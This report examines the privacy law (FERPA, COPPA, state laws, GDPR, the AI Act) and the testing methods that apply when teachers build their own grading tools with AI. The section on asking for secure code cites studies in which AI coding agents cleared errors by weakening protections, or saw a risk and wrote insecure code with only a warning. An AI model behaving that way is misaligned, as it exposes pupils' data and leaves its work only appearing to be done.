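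The department's list of model terms, which has the same title, shows what a school should look for. In the U.S. Department of Education's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2015), the warning signs include:

- a right to change the terms at any time without notice or consent
- a right to share data with subcontractors without telling the user
- a promise to bind other companies to the terms only "where feasible"
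- an irrevocable licence to distribute or display what users upload
- no commitment on security, or a weak one.

Clauses like these are common in terms written for the general public. They hardly matter for a guessing game, but when a class list is involved, a right to change the terms without notice undermines the school's direct control, because the company could allow itself new uses of the data soon after the teacher agrees. The department advises saving a copy of the terms and regularly checking for changes.

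It is also unsettled whether the contract binds the teacher or her district. The guidance describes the user who clicks to accept as the school or district, but a teacher may not have authority to sign for her district, and in the example she used her personal email address. If the contract binds only her, the school has no agreement and can hardly claim to control the data. If it binds the district, the district has accepted terms that nobody there has read.

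The guidance covers only services that students or parents use, so it would not apply to a mark calculator that only the teacher uses. FERPA itself would still apply, because the same companies receive the same list.

### When a parent asks to see or correct a mark

Parents have a right to inspect their child's education records, including those that an outside company holds, and the school must comply with a request within 45 days, or sooner in some states. If the teacher in the example moves to another district and the marks are still in her personal account, the school may be unable to produce them.

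Parents can ask for everything the tool holds about their child. *The Federal Update* (2026), a newsletter from the education law firm The Bruman Group, reports that the Department of Education has argued in recent investigations that FERPA does not distinguish a student's "official record" from other files. Those cases concerned records of pupils' gender identity, but the argument applies equally to a comments column in an AI-written behaviour tracker.

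FERPA also lets parents ask a school to amend a record they believe is inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, it must offer a hearing, and parents who lose the hearing can add a statement that stays with the record. For example, the parents of the pupil whose average fell from 80 to 64 because a tool counted excused work as zero could ask the school to correct the 64, and the school would have to answer them.

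To use this remedy, parents must first suspect an error, which is hard when every raw mark is right. The school then has to correct that pupil's record, but the procedure doesn't require it to check other pupils whose grades the same rule affected. The department has long held that parents can use this right to challenge an error in recording or calculating a mark, but not a teacher's judgment of the work. An essay mark from an AI model doesn't fit neatly into either category. If the teacher read the essay and agreed with the mark, it is her judgment, but if she never read it, a parent could argue that nobody made a judgment.

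Tools that ask pupils questions may also fall under the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, another federal law, which restricts surveys on eight sensitive subjects, including political beliefs, sexual behaviour, family income and religious practices. *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ellerson Ng, 2026) reports that the Department of Education now expects schools to get written parental consent before such a survey, where an option to decline was previously enough. The Bruman Group adds that the department applies this to every survey in a school that takes federal money. A teacher who builds a daily check-in app that asks how things are at home could break this rule without sending data to anyone outside the school.

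### Pupils under 13

Most sixth-graders are 11 or 12, so the teacher's tool also raises questions under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The law covers commercial online services that are directed to children under 13 or that actually know they are collecting personal information from them. These services must notify parents and get verifiable consent before collecting the information, and must let parents review it and have it deleted. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that enforces COPPA, sets out the current rule in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025).

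COPPA applies to information that comes from children online. A class list pasted in by the teacher comes from an adult, so FERPA is the relevant law. If a pupil types a name, a password or a message into the page, COPPA may apply as well.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) usually does not bind the school. Arent Fox's *FTC Clarifies Impact of COPPA in the Educational Setting* explains that schools are normally part of local government, not commercial operators. The companies behind the tool are commercial, but an app-building platform for the general public is not directed to children, so COPPA would cover it only if the company knew it was collecting their information. It is an open question whether a company has actual knowledge when a teacher types "for my sixth-grade class" in her request and only an AI model reads it.

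If COPPA does apply, the school can often consent for the parents. The FTC has said that a company may presume the school has the parents' permission if the company uses the information for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose. A model provider that also used pupils' messages to develop its own products would not meet that condition.

This arrangement has a weaker legal basis than schools might expect. The FTC's *Complying with COPPA* (2015), which answers common questions about the rule, states that it gives the views of staff and does not bind the Commission. In an earlier version, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *COPPA FAQs Redline*, staff recommended that the school or district, rather than individual teachers, decide whether a service is suitable.

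The FTC's 2025 amendments to the COPPA rule took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. Personal information now includes government-issued identifiers and biometric identifiers, such as data that could be used to recognise a child's face or voice, which matters for tools that record pupils. Companies also have stricter duties to delete data. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule* adds that they must name employees to coordinate a security programme, assess risks, and test and monitor their safeguards. The FTC also said that giving children's information to others to train AI requires separate parental consent, because training is not integral to the service.

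The FTC had planned to write school consent into the rule, with definitions of a school and an educational purpose. It dropped that part for now because the Education Department intended to change the FERPA regulations, and the two might have conflicted. Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025) lists this among the rule's notable omissions. The older guidance on schools therefore still applies.

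### State contracts and deadlines

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Continues to Update COPPA FAQs* (2015) reports an FTC staff warning that state laws, such as one in California, may also protect student data. State laws tend to be more specific than FERPA about what a school's contract must contain and how soon people must hear about a breach. The laws of New York, California and Illinois are among the best known. States amend these laws, so a district needs to check the current text before relying on a deadline.

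| State | Main law | What the school's contract must cover | Notice of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Education Law 2-d, with regulations from 2020 | Security plan, encryption, subcontractors, deletion, a parents' bill of rights | Company tells the school within 7 days; school tells the state within 10 and parents within 60 |
| California | Education Code section 49073.1 | School's control of the records, a ban on other uses, correction by parents, security, deletion | Contract must describe how parents will be told |
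| Illinois | Student Online Personal Protection Act, as amended from July 2021 | Data covered, purpose, security, deletion, how the two sides share the costs of a breach | Company tells the school within 30 days; school tells parents within 30 |

New York's regulations count an agreement that a user accepts by clicking as a contract. The law would therefore cover the platform's terms once the sixth-grade teacher clicked to accept them, but those terms would almost certainly lack what it requires. A company that sells to the public worldwide has no reason to attach a New York school's bill of rights for parents, and is unlikely to promise notice of a data breach within seven days. The regulations also tie schools' and contractors' security to a framework from the federal standards agency NIST, and a teacher working alone could not show that her tool meets it.

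Parents can wait more than two months to hear of a breach even when everybody meets New York's deadlines. If the company discovers a breach on 1 March, it can tell the school as late as 8 March, and the school can then tell parents as late as 7 May. In the example, the warning would go to the teacher's personal email address, so the school would learn of the breach only if she read the message and passed it on.

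California's law on school contracts has a more serious consequence, because a contract without the required terms can become void if the party at fault is notified and does not correct it. The state's other main law, the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, restricts companies directly, such as by banning them from selling student information or using it for targeted advertising. But it covers only services that companies designed and marketed for schools and know are used primarily for school purposes. Illinois law defines the companies it covers in much the same way.

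An app-building platform for the general public probably does not fit that definition. The state laws that put duties directly on companies may therefore not cover the companies behind a teacher's tool, although they would cover a firm selling a similar gradebook to schools. The school would then have to get the protections by contract, and it cannot negotiate a standard form.

Local rules can settle the matter before any of these laws does. According to a notice published by IS 281, a New York City school, the city's schools may not share pupils' identifiable information with vendors that have not gone through the city's approval system. A teacher there therefore may not enter that information into an unapproved platform, whatever the platform's terms.

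### Who answers for a breach

If a stranger finds the teacher's database open and copies the 28 pupils' marks, the school or district is responsible under FERPA, because the law binds institutions and not individual teachers. The U.S. Department of Education holds schools and districts responsible for compliance even when an outside provider caused the problem, so it suggests contracts that require the provider to compensate the school for violations. The standard terms the teacher accepted are likely to do the opposite, as Lovable's position on security shows.

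FERPA requires a school to keep a record of disclosures, but not to tell parents about a breach. That duty comes from state law. Parents can complain to the Education Department, but they cannot sue under FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the law gives individuals no rights they can enforce in court. A former student had won damages from a university that told a state agency about allegations against him, which kept him from becoming a teacher, and the Court threw out the FERPA part of his claim. Families may still have claims under state law, such as negligence.

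The department's ultimate penalty is to withdraw federal funding, though in practice it first asks the school to fix the problem. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Axios in August 2025 that the funding penalty "has been enforced exactly zero times." If a provider improperly passes on a school's records, the department can also have it barred from those records for at least five years.

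Enforcement has become more active since then. In August 2026 the department reached an agreement with Topeka Public Schools in Kansas over FERPA, according to The Bruman Group. Topeka denied breaking the law but settled to protect its funding and avoid legal costs. Two other Kansas districts refused to settle, and the department said it would take their cases to the Justice Department, which could lead to a loss of funding. All three cases concerned what schools tell parents about gender identity, so they are poor evidence of how the department would treat a gradebook leak. A district that learned of the leak, closed the database and told the families would probably not face a threat to its funding.

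The teacher's own risk depends mostly on her employer and her state. Her district can discipline her for breaking its software rules. Many states protect public employees from personal lawsuits over work done within their jobs, but it is uncertain whether that protection covers building an unapproved tool on a personal account. She is also the platform's customer, so if its terms require customers to keep their apps secure, she has agreed to do that.

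Laws and guidance for schools mostly assume that an outside supplier provides the software. Student Privacy Compass' *2025 EdTech Guide* (2025), for example, tells providers to obey privacy law and to help schools do so. A teacher-built tool has no such supplier. The builder works for the school, and the companies whose services the tool uses may not know that they are handling pupils' records. CoSN argues that such a tool becomes district software once it involves real students or data, so "I made it myself" is no exemption, and the tool must also meet other obligations, including accessibility and procurement rules. CoSN's view is advice, but it matches FERPA, which defines an education record as one maintained by the school or someone acting for it, whoever wrote the software.

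### Changes under way in December 2026

The Education Department has been planning new FERPA regulations. EDUCAUSE Review's *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025) gave January 2026 as the target for a proposal. By July the target was September, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026). A proposal needs public comment and a final version before it binds anyone, so the existing regulations still apply.

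The plans cover several points that matter for staff-built tools, including the definition of an education record and disclosures to outside vendors. The Bruman Group expects the definition to become broader. That could let parents see more of what teachers type into their own tools, although a regulation cannot remove the exception for private notes, which is in the statute. New rules on vendors could clarify whether a platform that a teacher chose can count as a school official. They would also allow the FTC to return to its postponed rules on school consent.

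Nixon Peabody suggests that the proposal may let parents and adult students sue for a court order requiring schools to comply, and possibly for legal fees. That would greatly change the risk for a district. But a regulation probably could not do it, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only Congress can create a right to sue under a federal law.

The federal government is pressing schools harder on parents' access to records. *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents* (Lumpkin, 2026) reports that the department issued a legal opinion on 2 December concluding that FERPA requires schools to give parents such records on request. The opinion does not bind the courts, but it guides federal agencies. The department's yearly letter to the states in August also raised concern about student information that reaches contractors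 and other outside services, and stressed that FERPA's limits on passing it on still apply. A district that does not know which tools its teachers have built cannot tell a parent what student information they contain or which companies have a copy.

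## What do European and British law require?

In Europe and Britain, a school is responsible for a tool made by a teacher in much the same way as for one it bought. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018. Norway also follows it, and the United Kingdom kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. The GDPR covers both private and state schools and protects almost any information about an identifiable person. Unlike the American law on student records, it does not make parents' consent the default requirement. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for AI systems that evaluate pupils' learning, but these do not apply until December 2027.

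### Who is responsible for a teacher's tool

The GDPR distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller is normally the school, the trust that runs it or the local authority. A teacher who builds a marks page for her class is doing the school's work, so she acts for the controller. She could become a controller herself if she used the class list for her own purposes, such as demonstrating the app to buyers.

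A school cannot easily avoid this role by saying that the app belongs to someone else. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, considers a similar health care case in its *Previously asked questions*. An organisation wants to monitor patients through outside apps but has little control over what the patients enter. The ICO thinks the organisation is likely to be a controller anyway, because it chose to use the apps and will use the data to make decisions.

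The app-building platform is normally a processor, and the GDPR requires the school to have a contract with it. The contract must limit the platform to the school's instructions, require it to keep the data secure, and make it delete or return the data when the service ends. The platform also needs the school's permission before it passes the data to other processors, such as a database company or an AI model provider. Business accounts often include such a contract, but a teacher's personal account may not. If the platform trains its own AI models on the marks, it goes beyond the school's instructions and becomes a controller for that use, and the school needs a legal basis for handing over the data.

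### Before real pupils go in

A school needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data. For a state school this is usually "public task", which means the use is necessary for the school's official work. The Department for Education's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA)*, a checklist for schools in England, recommends that basis for their official functions. Calculating marks clearly qualifies, but pasting real marks into a chat to show the AI system the columns probably does not. Pasting them also conflicts with data minimisation, the rule that a school should use no more personal data than it needs.

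Processing health information requires an additional legal condition. This would apply even to the seating planner described earlier if it recorded which pupils must sit near the front because of their eyesight. Storing only "front row" would reveal less.

Where the risk to people is likely to be high, the school must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts. This is a written account of what the tool will do with the data, why that is necessary, what could go wrong and how the school will prevent it. The Department for Education says that AI tools and educational technology may need one. The Scottish Government tells schools to complete one before introducing any AI tool that processes personal data. A small gradebook with no AI model may not legally need an assessment, but writing a short one would still make the teacher state who may see each record.

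The tool's security must also match the risk. A page showing pupils' marks with no access control would probably break this rule even if no stranger ever opened it.

Parents and pupils can ask for copies of the data, which the school must normally provide within a month. In the UK they can also complain to the school, which must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days.

### Breaches and fines

When a school learns of a data breach, it has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. The 72 hours include weekends. Since a teacher acts for the school, a regulator could count the 72 hours from when she finds out, not when she tells the head. If she discovers an open database on Friday afternoon and reports it on Monday morning, most of the 72 hours will have passed.

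In March 2019 Norway's data protection authority fined the city of Bergen NOK 1.6 million, about €170,000. Any user of the city's computer system had been able to open files with the login details of more than 35,000 primary school pupils and staff, along with birth dates and addresses. The logins gave access to the learning platform, which stored pupils' schoolwork and their teachers' assessments. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Administrative fine of €170,000 imposed on Bergen Municipality* (2019), the authority treated it as aggravating that most of the people affected were children and that the city had received several warnings, including one from an internal whistleblower. Bergen did not appeal.

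The fault resembles an access rule that lets any logged-in pupil read the whole class's marks. The fine came to about €5 per person. Bergen received a second fine in 2020, of NOK 3 million (about €276,000), over an app for communication between schools and parents (EFDPO, *Norwegian Data Protection Authority*, 2020).

Oslo's app is closer to a homemade tool, because it was developed for the city's schools. Parents and pupils used it to message staff. The Enforcement Tracker's *Oslo Municipal Education Department* records a fine of €120,000 in April 2019. Robin Data, which sells data protection software, reports that a weak login let outsiders see and change the data of more than 63,000 pupils. The city launched the app without enough security testing and with known holes. The regulator reduced the fine from a planned €200,000, partly because the city acted as soon as it heard of the problem.

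A school authority can also be fined when no one has been harmed. The Norwegian municipality of Rælingen put children's health information into Showbie, a commercial learning platform, without the necessary risk assessment, impact assessment or testing. The Norwegian data protection authority fined it NOK 500,000, about €47,500 (IAPP, *Norwegian DPA fines municipality NOK 500K*). The regulator considered that the infringement itself created a risk, whether or not it harmed the children (EFDPO, *Norwegian DPA*).

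These are all Norwegian cases against public authorities, and three of them concern systems much larger than a class tool. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. The ICO often prefers a public reprimand to a fine. In 2024 it reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which had introduced facial recognition for canteen payments without an impact assessment. A school that exposed 28 pupils' marks and reported it promptly would be unlikely to get a fine as large as Bergen's.

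### Marks that no person decides

European and British law now differ most on decisions that a computer makes alone. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR generally protects people from fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. None of these fits a state school easily. Marks do not normally depend on a contract, and a pupil can hardly consent freely when the school controls her grade. Unless national law allows it, a school in the EU should not let an AI model set final grades alone. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) connects an €825 million fine on Uber with Article 22.

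The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, calls this and a related change the "most material divergence from the EU GDPR since Brexit". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a school may generally make significant decisions automatically if it tells people about each decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. These limits might apply to an AI model that marks an essay in which a pupil describes her illness.

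Under the ICO's draft guidance from March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the rules on automated decision-making apply only if the system makes a decision, the decision is significant, and no person is meaningfully involved. In the ICO's view, a system that applies a rule set by a human is not making a decision. A gradebook whose code an AI wrote is therefore probably outside the rules if it counts homework as 40% because school policy requires it. An AI model that reads an essay and gives it 14 out of 20 is evaluating the pupil's work, and the ICO lists awarding grades among the areas where a decision may be significant. A mark on a practice quiz that affects nothing probably would not be significant.

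Gradebook code is harder to classify when the AI system chose a rule the teacher never mentioned, such as treating excused work as zero. No human set that rule, so the ICO's exception does not clearly cover it. The draft does not discuss this case.

Teachers may also overestimate how much human involvement they provide. Under the draft guidance, neither designing the system nor typing in the data counts. A person with the authority and training to change the result must review each decision before it takes effect. If a teacher spot-checks 15 of 150 essays, the other 135 marks are therefore fully automated. In November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so the details may change.

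A nominal human check may not be enough under EU law either. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. By analogy, if a teacher approves every suggested mark without reading the work, the marks may still count as automated decisions.

### What England's Department for Education advises

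The department advises staff on using AI tools, and its technical standards are mainly for suppliers. A teacher who builds a tool has to combine the two.

The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools* advises staff to ask the school's data protection officer or IT lead, use tools that the school has approved, and check the results. In its example, an administrator has a free AI tool draft an email about a child's behaviour and adds the child's name and class afterwards. A teacher can likewise have the AI build a gradebook for invented pupils. Staff may put real data into an AI tool only if the school has established that the tool protects the data and does not use it for training. The department removed a section on "open and closed" AI tools in March 2026, according to its *Updates* page, so staff can no longer rely on that distinction.

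The Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, cover automated marking. Under the standards, developers should carry out an impact assessment during development, test new versions before release, let administrators give users different permissions, and provide a way to complain. These requirements are sensible for a teacher's marking tool, but few teachers could meet them alone. The standards do not cover a gradebook that contains no AI model, even if an AI wrote all of its code.

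The department is also consulting on a certification scheme for educational technology and AI products. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the government would run the scheme and might make it compulsory if too few suppliers joined. It is unclear whether a tool built by a teacher would count as a product under the proposal.

### Marking tools under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes four educational uses of AI as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, judging what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating learning outcomes includes evaluations used to steer a pupil's learning, so even a tool that marks practice work could count as high-risk.

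Ordinary gradebook code should fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, whereas a gradebook only carries out fixed calculations. The Act's preamble excludes software whose rules only people have defined, so someone could argue that the exclusion does not cover a gradebook whose rules an AI wrote. That argument looks weak, because the definition concerns how the finished system works.

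The GDPR's basic duties apply to every tool in this table if it holds real pupils' data.

| Tool | Limits on automated decisions | AI Act's high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gradebook code that applies the school's stated rules | Probably do not apply | Do not apply |
| Gradebook code with a rule the AI system chose | Unclear | Probably do not apply |
| AI model suggests a mark; the teacher reads every essay and decides | Do not apply | Probably apply |
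| AI model's mark goes straight into a final grade | Apply | Apply |

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. Sorting scanned answers by question might qualify, as might improving the wording of comments a teacher has already written. The preamble also describes a system that checks, after a teacher has finished marking, whether her marks depart from her usual pattern, which would allow some uses of AI as a second check. A system that builds profiles of individual pupils cannot use the exemption. Borderline cases remain uncertain because, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, the European Commission published its guidelines on classification as a draft.

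A school that builds its own marking tool probably takes on a provider's duties. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name, even free of charge or only for their own use. The school might argue that a nameless tool in a teacher's account is not in service under the school's name. But Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that organisations also assume provider-level obligations when they repurpose someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. Saving a prompt for grading essays in a general chatbot could be enough.

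Those duties would be too much for most teachers. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. It also needs a quality management system and a formal assessment showing that the system complies. A school could more realistically buy a marking tool from a supplier that has done this work, though it would still have duties as a user.

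None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for education systems as 2 December 2027. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

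Systems already in service by the new date have a grace period, which ends early if someone significantly changes the design. A teacher who keeps asking an AI system to add features could easily lose the grace period. Under the Act's original text, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Two other rules already apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a teacher may not build a webcam tool that detects who is bored. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A homework helper that chats with pupils under a teacher's name would probably break that rule.

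## Which checks catch the errors, and what do they cost?

The most useful quick check for a gradebook tool is to run it on invented pupils whose correct grades the teacher has worked out by hand. Ten pupils can expose most of the grading faults described earlier, but this test doesn't show who else can read the data. The simplest protection against a leak is to keep names out of the tool. Slower checks make sense mainly for tools that hold real records or that several people rely on.

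### Leaving out names

Before a teacher shows an AI system her class list, she can replace the names with invented ones. This takes a few minutes and leaves the column layout intact for the AI system. If the finished tool has to hold real marks, she can give each pupil a random code and store the list matching codes to names separately.

A stranger who opened the database would then find marks but no names. Classmates might still recognise the only pupil who scored 98, and a comment such as "back from hospital" can also identify a pupil. Under the GDPR the coded list is still personal data, because the school can match the codes to pupils.

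Leaving out names doesn't make the grades more accurate. It can add an error if the teacher copies the finished grades back beside the names and the rows don't line up.

### Writing the grading rules down first

For the next check, the teacher writes half a page of plain sentences before the AI system produces any code. They should state what a blank means, how excused work counts, which score the tool drops, what happens when a category is empty, and when the tool rounds. She can also ask the AI system to list every grading decision it would have to make and to wait for her answers, which may bring up rules she has forgotten.

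*Vibe Coding in Production* (Basgen and Frain, 2026) describes a similar first step at Emerson College in Boston, where staff run seven vibe-coded apps. The builder writes a plan that states what the system is, what it is not, whom it serves and what success looks like. Later decisions go into the same plan so that the AI system does not contradict them.

Written rules also help with later checks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no written specification can only compare the code with itself. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the excused-work error. Code can still break a written rule, as Mancas found when *SchoolTrips* accepted birth dates that her request had ruled out.

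### Asking for secure code

A teacher can't specify security rules she has never heard of, but a general request may get the AI system to apply them. After auditing 200 apps, Deng and colleagues tested this on 70 of the flaws they had found. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an AI agent for the same feature again. They ran each of eight set-ups three times per flaw, 1,680 runs in all, then checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw had come back.

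| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline: short request from a non-expert, mid-level model (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 25.7% |
| Baseline, plus a request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Baseline, plus a security add-on for the agent | 11.9% |
| Baseline, plus a request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Baseline, plus a request to review its own changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
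| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

The baseline figure is the chance that an agent repeats one particular flaw that an AI system has made before, so it does not mean that a quarter of apps have a flaw.

Adding a few words about production to the request cut that chance by more than half, but using a stronger model made no difference. The detailed technical request did the most harm. Records of the runs suggest that the agent followed the instructions literally and used less of its own judgment about security. The researchers advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand, so a teacher who copies an impressive technical prompt from a website may get a less secure tool. It still makes sense for her to include her grading rules, because she understands them and the AI system cannot know them otherwise.

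No set-up eliminated the flaws that arose when the agent cleared an error by weakening a protection. These flaws returned in 48% of baseline runs and in 26% of runs with either of the two best set-ups. Results also varied by chance, with three identical runs producing a mix of safe and unsafe code in 22% of cases.

In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw returned, the agent identified the risk but still wrote the insecure code, often adding a warning or a comment instead of fixing it. A builder can therefore catch some of these flaws just by reading the agent's closing message and asking it to fix whatever it warns about.

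Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, tested a longer addition to the prompt. He had Claude Opus 4.8 write six web apps, including a blog, a small shop and an administrator's dashboard, and then write each one again with a security section at the end of the same prompt. The section was the same for all six apps and asked for, among other things, a check on every request to the server, passwords stored in scrambled form, secret keys kept out of the code, and limits on uploads.

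The six apps built from the plain requests had 51 confirmed flaws, and their six twins had 24. The plain versions had two critical flaws and 11 high-severity ones. The twins had none of either, and most of their flaws were minor configuration faults. Each twin had fewer flaws than its partner, which would happen by chance about one time in 64 if the section made no difference.

The evidence is still limited, because Andročec used one model, generated each version once, and judged every flaw himself. He also cites the SusVibes benchmark, where short hints about vulnerabilities barely helped. But his section and the production request had effects in the same direction, and both listed or implied protections without instructions for building them. A teacher can safely add both and state who may see and change each record, the one rule only she can supply.

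### Test pupils with known answers

A known-answer test runs a tool on cases whose correct result someone has worked out independently. Suppose a school has these rules:

- Homework counts for 20%, quizzes for 30% and the exam for 50%, and the tool turns every mark into a percentage first.
- The tool drops each pupil's lowest quiz percentage.
- Missing work counts as zero. Excused work does not count, and if a whole category is excused, the other categories share its weight in proportion.
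- The tool rounds the total once, with halves going up, and takes the letter from the rounded total. An A starts at 90, a B at 80, a C at 70 and a D at 60.

The first test pupil has homework marks of 90, 90 and 90, quiz marks of 60, 80 and 80, and an exam mark of 60. The other pupils have the same marks except where the table shows different ones.

| Test pupil | Right grade | Grade from a likely wrong rule |
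|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marks | 72, C | 82, B if every mark counts the same |
| One homework excused | 72, C | 66, D if excused work counts as zero |
| One homework missing | 66, D | 72, C if the tool skips blanks |
| Quizzes 60, 80 and one missing | 69, D | 72, C if the tool removes the blank, then drops the 60 |
| Excused from the exam | 84, B | 42, F if the weights are not adjusted |
| Quizzes 9/10, 12/20 and 35/50 | 72, C | 68, D if the tool drops the fewest points |
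| Exam 61 | 73, C | 72, C if halves go to the nearest even number |
| Homework 89, 90, 90; quizzes 70, 88, 89; exam 90 | 89, B | 90, A if the tool rounds twice |
| Quizzes 70, 89, 90; exam 90 | 90, A | 90, B if the letter comes from the unrounded total |
| 100 for everything | 100, A | 100, F if the tool compares marks as text |

Giving two of these pupils the same name also tests whether the tool matches marks by name. Testing with the ordinary pupil alone, the one a teacher is most likely to try, would reveal only one of the faults in the table.

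The set cannot test a rule that nobody listed, such as a penalty for late work. Real records may include such cases, so it is worth adding 20 records chosen at random. A sample of that size has about a four in five chance of revealing an error that affects 8% of pupils.

Working out the correct result for a test can be hard, even for people who program. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, gave 15 people who program in Python three small tasks each. In each task, participants had to find the correct function among five versions offered by an AI system. They succeeded 40% of the time with no help. When the AI system first showed them two example tests and asked whether the stated results were right, they succeeded 84% of the time. When they had to supply the expected results themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not reliably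 better than with no help.

Most of the mistakes were in awkward cases. One test asked for the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4 and 6, counting from 0. The answer is 0, but half of the people who had to work it out themselves said 3. Everyone who was shown 0 as the answer accepted it, though the researchers point out that people might also accept a wrong answer if the AI system suggested one.

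A teacher can therefore let the AI system suggest awkward test cases, but she should work out each grade from the written rules before looking at the tool's result. If the two differ, she needs to recheck both.

Once the right answers for the test pupils are known, the AI system can turn those pupils into automatic tests and run them after every change, which catches repairs that break something else. The teacher, not the AI system that wrote the code, still has to supply the expected answers. Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026), in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, found tests in 52.8% of 335 GitHub projects whose owners call them vibe-coded, compared with around 90% of popular projects. The share among vibe-coded projects reached 72.2% in late 2026.

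### Running the tool beside the old method

The teacher can keep her old gradebook going for a term and compare every grade with the new tool's. This tests the tool on the varied records of real pupils, and each difference points to an error in one method or the other. The old gradebook may be wrong, so she should use the written grading rules to settle each difference.

Typing every mark a second time would take her about four hours, assuming 150 pupils with 20 marks each and five seconds a mark. Running last year's marks through the tool takes less time and checks a whole year at once. The grades should match last year's unless the policy has changed.

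A parallel run can miss rare cases. If one pupil in 200 has an excused absence from an exam, a class of 28 has only a 13% chance of including such a pupil. The run also won't reveal errors in the teacher's spreadsheet if she told the AI system to copy it. It doesn't prevent leaks either, and the tool holds real marks throughout, so security checks have to come first.

### Review by a colleague

A colleague may notice problems that the builder cannot. Miguel Guhlin, who writes for TCEA, a Texas educational technology association, vibe-coded a free drawing app that collected no data. In *When Staff Build Their Own AI Apps*, he says that someone from another district pointed out that it lacked an accessibility statement and the paperwork that Texas districts expect. Fixing this took him many hours over a weekend.

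The colleague should know the work the tool does and try things that ought to fail. Guhlin suggests entering a wrong password five times, asking for a reset for an email address that does not exist, clicking a verification link twice, and signing up with an address already in use. He thinks these tests catch most login bugs, though he gives no figures. They won't reveal a database that sends every pupil's marks to the browser. A colleague who does not program won't find that either, because the ability to check code depends on experience, as Fawzy and colleagues found.

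### Review by a separate AI

Asking another AI model to review the code takes minutes. In Song's experiment, a single review by GPT-5.4, the best reviewer, found 38% to 40% of the planted errors, and one by the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% to 24%. If the teacher has only the model that wrote the code, she should ask once, in a new chat, because asking it to review its work a second time in the original chat gave significantly worse results.

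The reviewers were worst at noticing omissions. They found 35% to 58% of factual errors but only 14% to 21% of missing functions, and a forgotten grading rule is a kind of missing function. Giving GPT-5.4 the original request made almost no difference to its score. This seems to be only weak evidence against written specifications, because many of the planted errors were factual mistakes or contradictions that a reviewer could spot in the work itself. A reviewer would need to be told a school's policy on excused work, because it is not in the code.

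AI reviewers also raise false alarms. Fewer than a third of GPT-5.4's reports matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real faults. Severity labels were little help in sorting the reports, because models also rated more than half of their unmatched reports major or critical.

Security reviews have the same difficulty. Guhlin recommends asking an AI system to check the app against OWASP's list of common web risks, which he says reveals the serious problems. Deng and colleagues' more thorough audits took about 39 minutes of computing time per app. Even after the researchers merged duplicates, 44% of the reported flaws were not real or exploitable, and a teacher would have no way to tell which.

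### A professional security test

A professional tester tries to break into the app and knows which warnings to ignore. Andročec compared the methods such testers use and confirmed 75 flaws. Of these, 28 appeared only in automatic scans of the code, 24 only in scans of the running app, and 11 only in tests by hand. More than one method found the other 12.

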